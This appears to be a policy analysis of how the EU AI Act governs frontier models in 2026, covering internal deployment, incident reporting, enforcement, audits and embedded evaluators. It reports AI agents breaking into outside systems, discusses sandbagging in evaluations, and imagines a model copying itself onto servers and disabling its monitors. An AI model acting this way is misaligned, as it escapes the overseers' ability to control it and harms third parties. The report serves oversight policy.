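Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which in the Act means planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches someone else's server is probably not such a trial, so the exclusion would still apply.

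The complications come from Recital 97, reproduced in the European Union's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*. Its reasoning on internal use has four steps:

1. A company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. The model then counts as placed on the market.
2. The duties for models nevertheless do not apply if the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
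3. Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to their duties, because of the harm they could do.
4. Models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market are not general-purpose models in the legal sense.

The third and fourth steps conflict when a company uses a very capable unreleased model for research. In its 2024 questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission said that the exception for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, but this does not settle how far the research exception extends.

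In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and that any later development by the provider is part of the same model. A further-trained version of a model already on the market therefore does not count as a new, unreleased model. The guidelines also count some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including its use in processes essential to providing a service to others.

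The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes furthest in addressing these risks. Signatories to its safety chapter accept that evaluation is "integral along the entire model lifecycle". They must consider whether a model can automate AI research, a capability the Code treats as a source of systemic risk. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model themselves, including to develop or monitor other models. But those reports are due only at release, and the Code cannot widen the scope of the Act.

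### Two readings

Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued in September 2026 that internal research models and pre-release tests are generally outside the Act, so incidents in a controlled test might fall under none of its rules. Huijts also found that the Digital Services Act helps little when the model is not part of a regulated platform or search engine.

Commission Vice-President Virkkunen gave a broader account a month earlier. She told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in an interview that models must be continuously assessed and monitored, "including after they enter the market" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). The word "including" implies that monitoring starts before release, but she was speaking to a general audience and did not discuss Article 2(8).

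The text of the AI Act gives some support to the view that its chapter on general-purpose AI models applies before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The notification deadline in Article 52 also usually falls before training ends, which would make little sense if the chapter had no effect before release.

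Huijts's reading is better supported on testing, because Article 2(8) explicitly excludes it, and a recital, guideline or voluntary code cannot override an article. Article 55 can also be read more narrowly, as requiring a provider to account for the risks of development only from the day it releases the model.

The broader reading is better for internal use, at least within the EU. Once employees rely on a model in their daily work, the company has put a system into service, and the duties apply to the model under steps 1 and 3 of Recital 97. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would cover a company's weaker internal AI tools but exempt its most capable ones. However, the argument for the broader reading depends heavily on a recital, and no court has ruled on it.

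Companies could also point to Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow. He compares it with the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small-scale laboratory research more leniently than research to develop a product. He would count training a deliberately deceptive model to study deception as science, but not using a model to speed up the training of its commercial successor. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since scientific research can also be large in scale, as with particle accelerators.

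Under these distinctions, the incidents of 2026 may not all have the same legal status. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before release, so it gives a provider little protection if the model was already on the EU market when a test went wrong. If the model had never left the company, the exclusion probably applies.

### One model, month by month

Suppose Halden, the fictional company, trains a model from scratch in 2027. The run uses about 10^25 FLOP a month for four months. After training, 300 employees use the model to write code and plan experiments, and twenty of them work in Dublin.

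| Month | What happens | Duties if they begin at release | Duties if they cover the whole lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts on 4 January | Notify the Commission by 18 January | The same |
| February to April | The total passes 10^25 FLOP and reaches 4 × 10^25 | None | Protect the weights, test the model at set points and reduce any risks found |
| May | Employees start using the model | None | Judge the risks acceptable before this use begins |
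| June | In a cybersecurity test, the model breaks into another company's server; Halden learns of this on 10 June | None | Report by 15 June under the Code |
| September | Halden releases the model in the EU | All the duties in Article 55 | The same duties continue |

January is the least controversial month. The Act could be read strictly to mean that a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose model, but that reading would leave Article 52 with almost no purpose.

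Between February and April, the Act itself probably requires nothing more. In its summary of Pistillo's paper, Apollo Research places pre-training and later training outside the Act until a company deploys the model, but the paper itself leaves open whether Article 2(8) exempts all of this work or only some. By signing the Code, Halden promised to manage risks throughout this period, but the AI Office would struggle to fine it for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act.

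In May, the twenty employees in Dublin matter more than the 280 elsewhere because putting a system into service requires use in the EU, and they are the ones using it there. Without them, Halden could argue that it had neither put a system into service nor placed a model on the market in the EU.

The June incident raises two disputes. One is whether Article 2(8) excludes the test from the Act. The other is whether the break-in is a serious incident, since the Act, unlike the Code, counts only incidents that lead to certain harms. Other laws apply regardless. For example, if the server held personal data, the company that owns it normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority.

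By September both readings have much the same result. Halden must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and it could not credibly claim to have done so if it ignored the June break-in. The AI Office may therefore learn of the incident three months late, or not at all if Halden decides never to release the model.

### A clear duty for internal deployment

Parliament and the Council could end the dispute over May with one sentence that treats a provider's own use of a systemic-risk model as placing it on the market. Training and contained tests could remain exempt. California's SB 53 already expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

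The change would add little to what signatories of the Code must do, because they have already made a similar promise. It would also bind developers that did not sign, such as Meta. The main benefit would be timing, since Halden would have to complete its assessment and safeguards in April instead of September.

The hard part of drafting is defining where testing ends. An engineer who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug is both testing and using it, and a company could call everything a test. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways companies may arrange their activities to fall outside the Act or within one of its exemptions. The paper calls this "avoision" because it lies between lawful avoidance and evasion.

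A model's access is a better criterion than its purpose, because an inspector can check access in a company's records. The duty could begin when a model can change the company's real code, training systems or security tools, whether or not Halden described the work as research. A model that answers questions in a sealed environment would remain exempt.

### Notice before internal use

Article 52 tells the Commission that a large model will exist, but not what its developer intends to do with it. A second notice, two weeks before internal use begins, could cover:

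- which tasks the model will do, and which of the company's systems it can change;
- how closely people will supervise it;
- the results of the latest tests for dangerous capabilities;
- whom officials can call at any hour if something goes wrong.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends the less formal step of companies sharing selected information about internal deployments with governments. SB 53 is again a precedent. It requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a state emergency office, normally every three months. In Halden's case, the AI Office would receive notice in mid-April, five months before the release.

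The notice would not give officials the power to object, so its value depends on whether someone reads it and can ask informed questions. To use invented figures, if fifteen companies each filed two notices a year, a small team could handle the thirty short documents. More frequent notices, such as one for every new version of a model, would soon become a formality.

### Incident reports from testing

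The EU already requires reports of near misses in aviation. A 2014 regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff to report safety problems within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, and largely protects them from punishment for honest mistakes. Airlines and authorities can then look for patterns in the reports before an accident happens.

A similar rule for AI would need to define reportable events narrowly, because models often fail tests. It could require a report when a model acts on a computer outside the company without permission, copies its own weights, or disables the software that monitors it, whether or not this causes harm. SB 53 usefully excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. With a similar exclusion, Halden would not have to report a test in which it invites the model to attack a dummy server, but it would have to report the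 June break-in.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Voluntary contact arguably worked in these cases, but a company under more commercial pressure might wait, and one that does not check its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic's tests dated back to April, and the public heard of them at the end of July. The rule should oblige companies to keep and review records of their tests, with the reporting deadline running from the day they should have noticed an incident.

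Companies would report less candidly if the Commission could fine them for anything they admitted. A possible compromise, based on the aviation approach, would penalize concealment heavily but would not penalize a reported mistake unless the company was grossly negligent.

Of the three provisions, incident reporting has the strongest case. It requires no judgement about how dangerous a model might become, and ministers can cite the 2026 cases as concrete examples. A revision of the Code could introduce it for signatories within months, but binding everyone else would require an amendment.

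### Secrecy, research and laboratories abroad

A company that gives notice before using a model internally reveals that it has an unusually capable unreleased model. That information would be valuable to competitors and to foreign intelligence services looking for weights to steal. EU officials have a legal duty of confidentiality and already hold companies' unredacted safety frameworks, but a thief who broke into the AI Office could learn which companies to target. The best protection is to collect less information, because neither a notice nor an incident report needs to include the model's design or training method. When reporting an incident, a company can describe the damage first and give the technical details later in a secure meeting.

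The objection about research freedom is strongest against rules on training and experiments. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and the treaties commit the EU to promoting it. A university should not have to notify the EU before it studies a flawed model. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP already excludes nearly all academic work, and much safety research uses small models. For instance, OpenAI recently trained models similar to its outdated GPT-2 to make their inner workings easier to understand. The rules would still affect a few experiments above the threshold, including some that aim to make large models safer, so the rules would need a short deadline or an exemption for sealed environments.

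The Act's territorial reach is the most serious obstacle, because most leading laboratories are outside the EU. Pistillo finds two ways Article 2 might cover them. A foreign company's employees in the EU may count as deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system, and the Act also applies when a system runs abroad but people use its output in the EU. Both concern systems rather than models, and a company could avoid them by denying its Dublin office access to the model. Article 114 of the Treaty may also be too weak a legal basis, as with other duties on models that stay inside a laboratory.

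The EU could avoid much of this difficulty by attaching the duties to a model's release. Anyone who places a systemic-risk model on the EU market would have to show that they had assessed it before using it internally and had reported incidents on time. Halden could keep its work in California, but it would risk a fine in September if it failed to report an incident in June. The legal basis would also be firmer, because the model would by then be a product on the internal market.

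This approach does not cover models that their developers never sell in Europe. A narrower rule could require those developers, wherever they are based, to report any damage their models do to computer systems in the EU. The Commission could enforce this rule against companies with other products or assets in Europe, but it would receive the reports only after the damage was done.

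## From August 2026: Enforcement and checks on what companies declare

The Commission gained the power to penalise breaches of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. This came within days of Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three outside organisations. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change this date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

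### From a request to a recall

The Commission acts through the AI Office and can increase pressure on a company in steps. Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, releases its model in September 2027 without reporting the June break-in, and a newspaper reveals the break-in in October.

1. Request for information (Article 91). The AI Office demands Halden's test logs, incident records and risk assessment. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, officials must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
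2. Evaluation (Article 92). If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code.
3. Mitigation (Article 93). If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require Halden to reduce the risk, for example by cutting the model off from hacking tools.
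4. Restriction, withdrawal or recall (also Article 93). The Commission can limit who may use the model in the EU, stop its supply, or have copies already in use disabled.
5. Fine (Article 101). Halden can be liable for breaching its duties or for refusing to cooperate in any of the earlier steps. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With an invented turnover of €2 billion, Halden would risk €60 million.

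The Commission can skip steps. For example, it could fine Halden for the missing incident report based on documents alone. But an order to mitigate a systemic risk depends on an evaluation, so the Commission cannot make full use of that power unless it can test models well.

Most cases may end earlier, in a "structured dialogue" that the AI Office can open before demanding access or measures. Halden, for example, might offer to isolate its test computers and let outsiders review its logs. The Commission can make such commitments binding and close the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement is quicker than a fine, but it works only if someone checks that the company keeps its promises.

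Under Article 101, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or refusing access is the full 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Mondaq reports. Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million. Under that lower maximum, a company with an alarming test result could have saved money by hiding it.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Article 101 also requires the Commission to set out the detailed procedure in an implementing act, and the company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how long this can take. Christoph recalls that the Act's duties for very large platforms began in August 2023 and that the Commission opened a case against X within months. The Commission imposed the first fine under that Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened in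 January 2027 would end around the start of 2029, when the model would be long out of date.

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also learn of a problem from people outside the company's official channels. According to The Brussels Times, the scientific panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. The panel had formally started a year earlier, although DLA Piper (2025) already expected delays. The panel can issue alerts that can lead to designation, and it can also warn the Commission that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use any of its powers or decide not to act.

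Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain about its provider. They see the model's faults every day, but many will hesitate to complain because their business depends on the provider. Anyone else can use a general complaints tool.

Whistleblowers matter most for what happens before release, because often only employees know about it. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the Commission launched a tool in late 2025 for confidential reports to the AI Office. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of the Act. That would help Halden's twenty employees in Dublin but do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose contract falls under Californian law. California's SB 53 protects some laboratory employees who warn state or federal authorities, which do not include the AI Office.

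### The requests so far

The Commission used its new powers quickly. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that it had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which cannot be right if Borak had already reported them.)

Some of the requests concerned the security of models, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mondaq reports that this second group alone included more than 30 companies, so most of the requests probably had little to do with catastrophic risk.

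In October the Commission confirmed that it had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, officials had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

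Virkkunen explained the second round to journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, more honesty from the companies would not have helped much, and officials would need to check the logs for incidents the companies had missed.

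Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but that requirement comes from the Code. The Commission could argue that a modern evaluation under Article 55 always requires outside experts, but it would have to win that argument in court against Meta, which did not sign the Code.

The Commission had not opened a formal case by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests.

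Any such case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for testing before release, in Article 2(8). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has taken a broader view, telling AFP that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The exemption contains no such condition. Four members of Parliament, including Benifei, maintain that the Act does not cover testing and that Europeans are therefore unprotected. A formal case might produce a ruling on the question.

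### Staff and money

Estimates of the AI Office's size differ. In June 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with a technical background (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The AFP report with Regnier's remarks gives about 125 for the whole office. Vacancies and different ways of counting could explain the gaps, but none of the figures suggests growth.

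The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies (WSOC-TV, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). A call for about 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, closed on 8 September and may cover the same posts. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, fewer than the 100 that the Code's chairs wanted in 2025. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

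The office also buys expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. One lot covers the safety of AI agents. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP and forty models exceed it, the tender comes to about €227,000 per model, enough to pay perhaps two specialists for a year.

In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, more than ten times the value of the EU tender. The British sum also paid for staff and research, so the real gap is smaller. The institute has no legal right to see models, so it depends on agreements with developers. The EU can demand access but has few people to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands, and either could assign more specialists to a single model than the Commission has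 for all models.

Criticism of this gap grew after the summer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the liability proposal, called enforcement "not on the level" he would like and said the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. It also summarises a New York Times article that blamed staffing and budget limits for slowing enforcement. Benifei wants the office to have operational independence and more technical staff.

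The complaint about resources has more merit than the complaint about pace. Officials sent their first requests within four weeks of gaining the power to do so, but judging the answers takes people who can tell when a company's explanation of a failed test is implausible. The more demanding steps need many more such people.

### Checking the computation a company declares

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to the heads of EU governments. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims, such as those about computation and test results.

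The description is largely accurate, because providers write all the notifications, incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports that the AI Office receives through EU SEND, a European Commission platform. Even the external evaluators under the Code work for the company whose model they test.

Computation is the easier claim to check. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and its rental records show 5,000 accelerators running for 90 days. At peak speed these chips would perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, so the declared figure implies an average of only 23% of peak. At the 35% assumed in the earlier example, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold. The discrepancy doesn't prove the declaration false, because chips break down and engineers run experiments on them, but officials can use it to decide which logs to request.

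An auditor can also check the logs. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The auditor picks some intervals at random, has the company repeat the training between one saved copy and the next, and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. If the records for 5% of the intervals are false, checking 60 intervals gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. For a run divided into 1,000 intervals, that means repeating 6% of the training, which is expensive but possible.

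This method confirms that the declared run took place, but it cannot reveal a run in another data centre that the developer left out. To find an undeclared run, officials need information from chip suppliers, electricity companies or cloud providers, but Article 91 covers only the provider of the model. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that Europe hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, so most of the evidence is abroad. The identity checks on cloud customers discussed earlier would help only if other countries adopted them too.

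Catching lies about training compute matters little for now, because the leading developers do not hide that their models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Checks would matter more for new developers whose models are near that threshold, or if the EU added a higher one with stricter duties.

### Checking test results

False or careless test results are the greater danger, because a company's safeguards depend on them. Officials already receive a few random samples from each evaluation. They could also rerun the company's automated tests, which takes little effort once they have access. They could add tests of their own that the company has never seen, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test it knows.

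Officials must also be sure that they are testing the model the company sells. Halden could file a digital fingerprint with the AI Office. The fingerprint is a short number, calculated from the model's weights, that changes if anyone alters a single weight. An inspector would recalculate it on the computers that serve customers.

Tests on people are much harder to repeat. In Halden's trial, 24 of 60 novices completed the laboratory task with the model's help. If the AI Office ran its own trial and 30 of 60 succeeded, the two results would give different impressions of the model, but chance alone could easily explain the difference. To distinguish reliably between true success rates of 40% and 50%, each trial would need about 385 novices. Observing Halden's trial, or reviewing its recordings and raw data afterwards, would cost far less.

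A model may also perform below its real ability, which is known as sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging". The institute argues that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Outside evaluators usually query a model through the same kind of interface as customers, and cannot examine its weights or internal signals. With that access they could, for instance, briefly retrain a copy on the tested skill and see whether its score jumps.

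Article 92 is broad enough to allow deeper access, but that access has to happen somewhere secure. The Commission is building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let officials work without the company watching, but storing copies of the most valuable weights there would give thieves another place to attack. Testing on the company's computers avoids the extra copy but lets the company control what evaluators see.

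Routine checks would need a firmer legal basis. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model if information is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. The second ground could support a broad testing programme, but a company might object that officials need a reason to suspect its specific model. A revised Code could provide for routine checks on signatories, and legislators could add an audit duty to Article 55 to cover other companies.

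The office would have to ration its staff. If five people spent eight weeks on each model, forty models would take about 36 person-years at 44 working weeks a year, which is a year's work for nearly the whole safety unit. Ten models would take about nine person-years. The office could therefore audit every model at the frontier and a random selection of the rest.

Whether a one-in-four chance of an audit would deter a dishonest company depends on the penalty. If auditors find half of all false statements, Halden's expected loss from lying is at most 0.25 × 0.5 × €60 million (the maximum fine), or €7.5 million, which is less than a day and a half of its revenue. Publicity and lawsuits would add to that, but a company racing to release a model first might well accept the risk. A fine at this level needs to be backed by a stronger sanction, and the only one in the Act is removal from the market.

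### Withdrawal when Europe depends on foreign models

A threat to remove a model works only if the company believes the Commission would carry it out. European companies and public bodies increasingly rely on American models, so an order to withdraw one would immediately hurt them as well as the developer. An EU official admitted anonymously to AFP that, for this reason, the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms. The Commission also has to contend with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

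In June 2026 the US government showed how this dependence can be used against Europe when it restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users outside the United States. The advisory French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that a "kill switch" in foreign hands was no longer hypothetical. The restrictions also hampered supervision. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access from a provider, but a provider under a US export order could face US penalties for complying.

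The episode weakens the threat of withdrawal because a government that has just protested at losing access to a model will find it awkward to order the same loss itself. But it also supports the threat, because European users did without the newest models for a time while older and rival models remained available. Losing one model is much less harmful than losing American AI altogether.

The Commission has also been firmer on fines than its reputation suggests. etailment reports that it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, despite repeated American complaints. But a fine takes nothing away from European users, so this is only weak evidence that the Commission would order a withdrawal.

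Narrower measures are more believable. The Commission could require Halden to switch off its model's cyber tools in the EU, limit the model to verified customers, or go back to the previous version until it has fixed a fault. Customers would lose a few months of progress but keep their supplier. The measures would still hurt Halden, especially if it needed investors' confidence; Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for stock market listings, according to an essay summarised in Uuk's October newsletter.

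A model removed from Europe would still run elsewhere, so removal helps mainly by pressuring the developer to fix the model for everyone.

Benifei and the anonymous official want Europe to reduce its dependence by building its own technology, and Benifei proposes a publicly funded laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The French council likewise calls for more computing power and for efforts to attract foreign engineers. All of this would take years. Open models from China are the quicker substitute, but the Centre for Future Generations warns that relying on them uncritically would only replace one dependency with another.

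## Autumn 2026: Evaluators inside laboratories and power to stop development

The Commission can order a model off the market only after its release, and it depends on the developer for most of its evidence. In autumn 2026 the Hungarian government and the chief executive of Anthropic each proposed placing independent experts inside laboratories while models are still in training and giving an authority the power to stop development.

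### From outside tests to embedded evaluators

Parliament only suggested independent experts in 2023, and Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, but the 2025 Code of Practice generally requires its signatories to use them. A signatory can do without them if its model matches a safe reference model, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception had a practical purpose because few organisations could test for biological risks in 2025, but a company may also find nobody because it offers evaluators too little money or access.

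Evaluators under the Code usually test a model for a few weeks before release and do not see how the company trained it or whether staff followed their own safety rules. On 12 September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to this immediately and asked governments to require it of others.

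Amodei's reason for admitting evaluators was that, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Evaluators were already working inside Anthropic by the end of November, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

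In the fictional Halden case, external evaluators under the Code might arrive in August 2027, a month before the release, and never hear of the June break-in. Embedded evaluators would be there on 10 June, when Halden discovers the break-in, and could tell the AI Office the same day. They might not prevent such an accident, though. In 2026 OpenAI itself needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents had probably carried it out.

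### Access, independence and secrecy

Employees of an AI company do not all have the same access, so a law would have to specify what evaluators can see. Evaluators need training logs, incident records and internal safety discussions. They must also be able to run their own tests on unreleased models and talk to engineers without a manager present. They do not need their own copy of the weights, because they can work on the company's computers.

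Payment is a harder problem. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. Few organisations can afford that policy. Financial auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and EU law tries to limit the resulting pressure. Listed companies must normally change auditors after ten years, and an auditor's fees for other services to a client may not exceed 70% of its audit fees from that client.

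Embedded evaluators face more pressure than auditors because they work beside the staff every day and may hope for a job at the company. Rotating them every year or two would help, as would banning them from joining the company soon after they leave the team. Officials could also fund the evaluators through a levy on the companies, like the one the Commission already collects from the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. If six evaluators worked at each of ten companies and each cost €250,000 a year, the levy would have to raise €15 million a year. That is more than the €9.08 million tender for outside help with risk assessment, but it would cost the EU budget nothing.

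| | Code of Practice, 2025 | Amodei, September 2026 | Hungary, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | Outsiders the company appoints | A third-party team, such as METR | EU experts, vetted in advance |
| When they work | Mostly before release | Continuously | From development and testing onwards |
| Status | Binding on signatories in practice | Voluntary until governments require it | Compulsory |
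| Power to stop a model | None | None | Yes |

A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can choose undemanding ones, write the contract, restrict what they publish, and end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. A law could let the AI Office keep a list of approved teams and assign one to each company, which could object only on specific grounds such as a conflict of interest. The evaluators would report to the AI Office without needing the company's approval.

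Companies have good reason to worry about secrecy, because an evaluator who moves from one laboratory to another knows the first company's methods, even without taking any files. Security clearance, which Hungary proposes, mainly guards against spies. Preventing commercial leaks requires other measures, such as a waiting period before an evaluator can work at a rival.

Amodei cites bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. But access alone does not ensure that problems are fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the US Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

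### Hungary's October paper

Hungary's proposal would give evaluators that missing power. In October the government issued an informal discussion paper meant to start an international debate. Technology minister Zoltán Tanács described the central idea in remarks that the Hungarian news site 444 published on 1 December. The EU would set up a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of experts on the most advanced systems. They could join at the development and testing stage, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on models they considered dangerous.

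The paper also proposes making independent evaluators compulsory in leading laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Politico, which saw the paper, reported that Hungary wanted these evaluators "pre-vetted" and security-cleared so that they could act before an incident. Hungary also wanted a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of a model, Politico reported. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* summarises Politico's report.

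Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that EU members can achieve much more together than separately. The first point is persuasive, since a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The second depends on whether the EU can recruit enough experts. Placing six at each of ten companies would take sixty, but the AI Office's whole safety unit had only a little over forty people in June.

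Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, explains why recruitment is difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute pays technical experts twice the normal civil-service salary by counting their pay as research spending, while technology specialists at the AI Office get contracts that the Commission renews annually for at most six years. The British institute published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, but Britain had no legal power to act on the results. Farrell therefore suggests combining British expertise with the EU's enforcement powers. FAST could do this if the EU let British specialists join.

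If the evaluators who inspect a laboratory can also stop development, engineers who think a frank remark could shut down months of work will be less open with them. It would be safer for the evaluators to report and for other officials to decide, except in an emergency, when the evaluators could stop development for a few days.

### A plan for losing control

Finland and Estonia made a more modest request just before EU leaders met in November. In a letter that Politico published on 12 November, they asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents and for an "independent capacity" to assess the most advanced models and their risks. They also called for investment in European models, partly to give Europe more influence over the technology.

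A response plan matters because the AI Act's procedures assume that a provider still controls its model. Suppose Halden's model copies itself onto rented servers in Ireland, Poland and Spain on a Friday night. Withdrawing it from sale would accomplish nothing. A workable plan might run as follows:

1. Halden calls a number at the AI Office that somebody answers at any hour, and sends the information needed to recognise the copies.
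2. The AI Office alerts the three national contact points and, as a precaution, the other 24.
3. Each contact point asks its national cybersecurity team and the hosting companies to isolate the servers. They keep the data so that investigators can examine it.
4. The AI Office decides with Halden whether to shut down other versions of the same model, and tells the public what to do if services fail.
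5. The contact points report back until nobody has seen an active copy for an agreed period.

The EU could add AI incidents to its existing networks for cyberattacks and radiological emergencies. Governments could set up contact points and hold exercises by agreement, without amending the AI Act. They would need a law to require companies to contact those points or to let officials order a hosting company to disconnect servers.

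National governments have been slow with simpler tasks, such as naming authorities to enforce the AI Act. According to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), 16 countries had still not properly named one by early November, fifteen months after the deadline. Ten had made only provisional choices, and six, including Hungary, had made none. Estonia's digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, wants a central EU authority instead, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. A single office would be quicker to create, but people in Ireland, Poland and Spain would still have to disconnect the servers there.

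### What could trigger a stop order

The Commission's current powers would not let it stop the training of Halden's model, because Article 93 concerns models on the market and Article 2(8) exempts most development. A power to halt training or internal use needs an amendment that specifies when officials can use the power. Tanács spoke of models judged to be risky, which is too vague for a company to plan around.

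Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, offers more precise options. It sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

- companies assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents;
- a government agency, or a third party that it authorises, tests and audits models, and the authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable;
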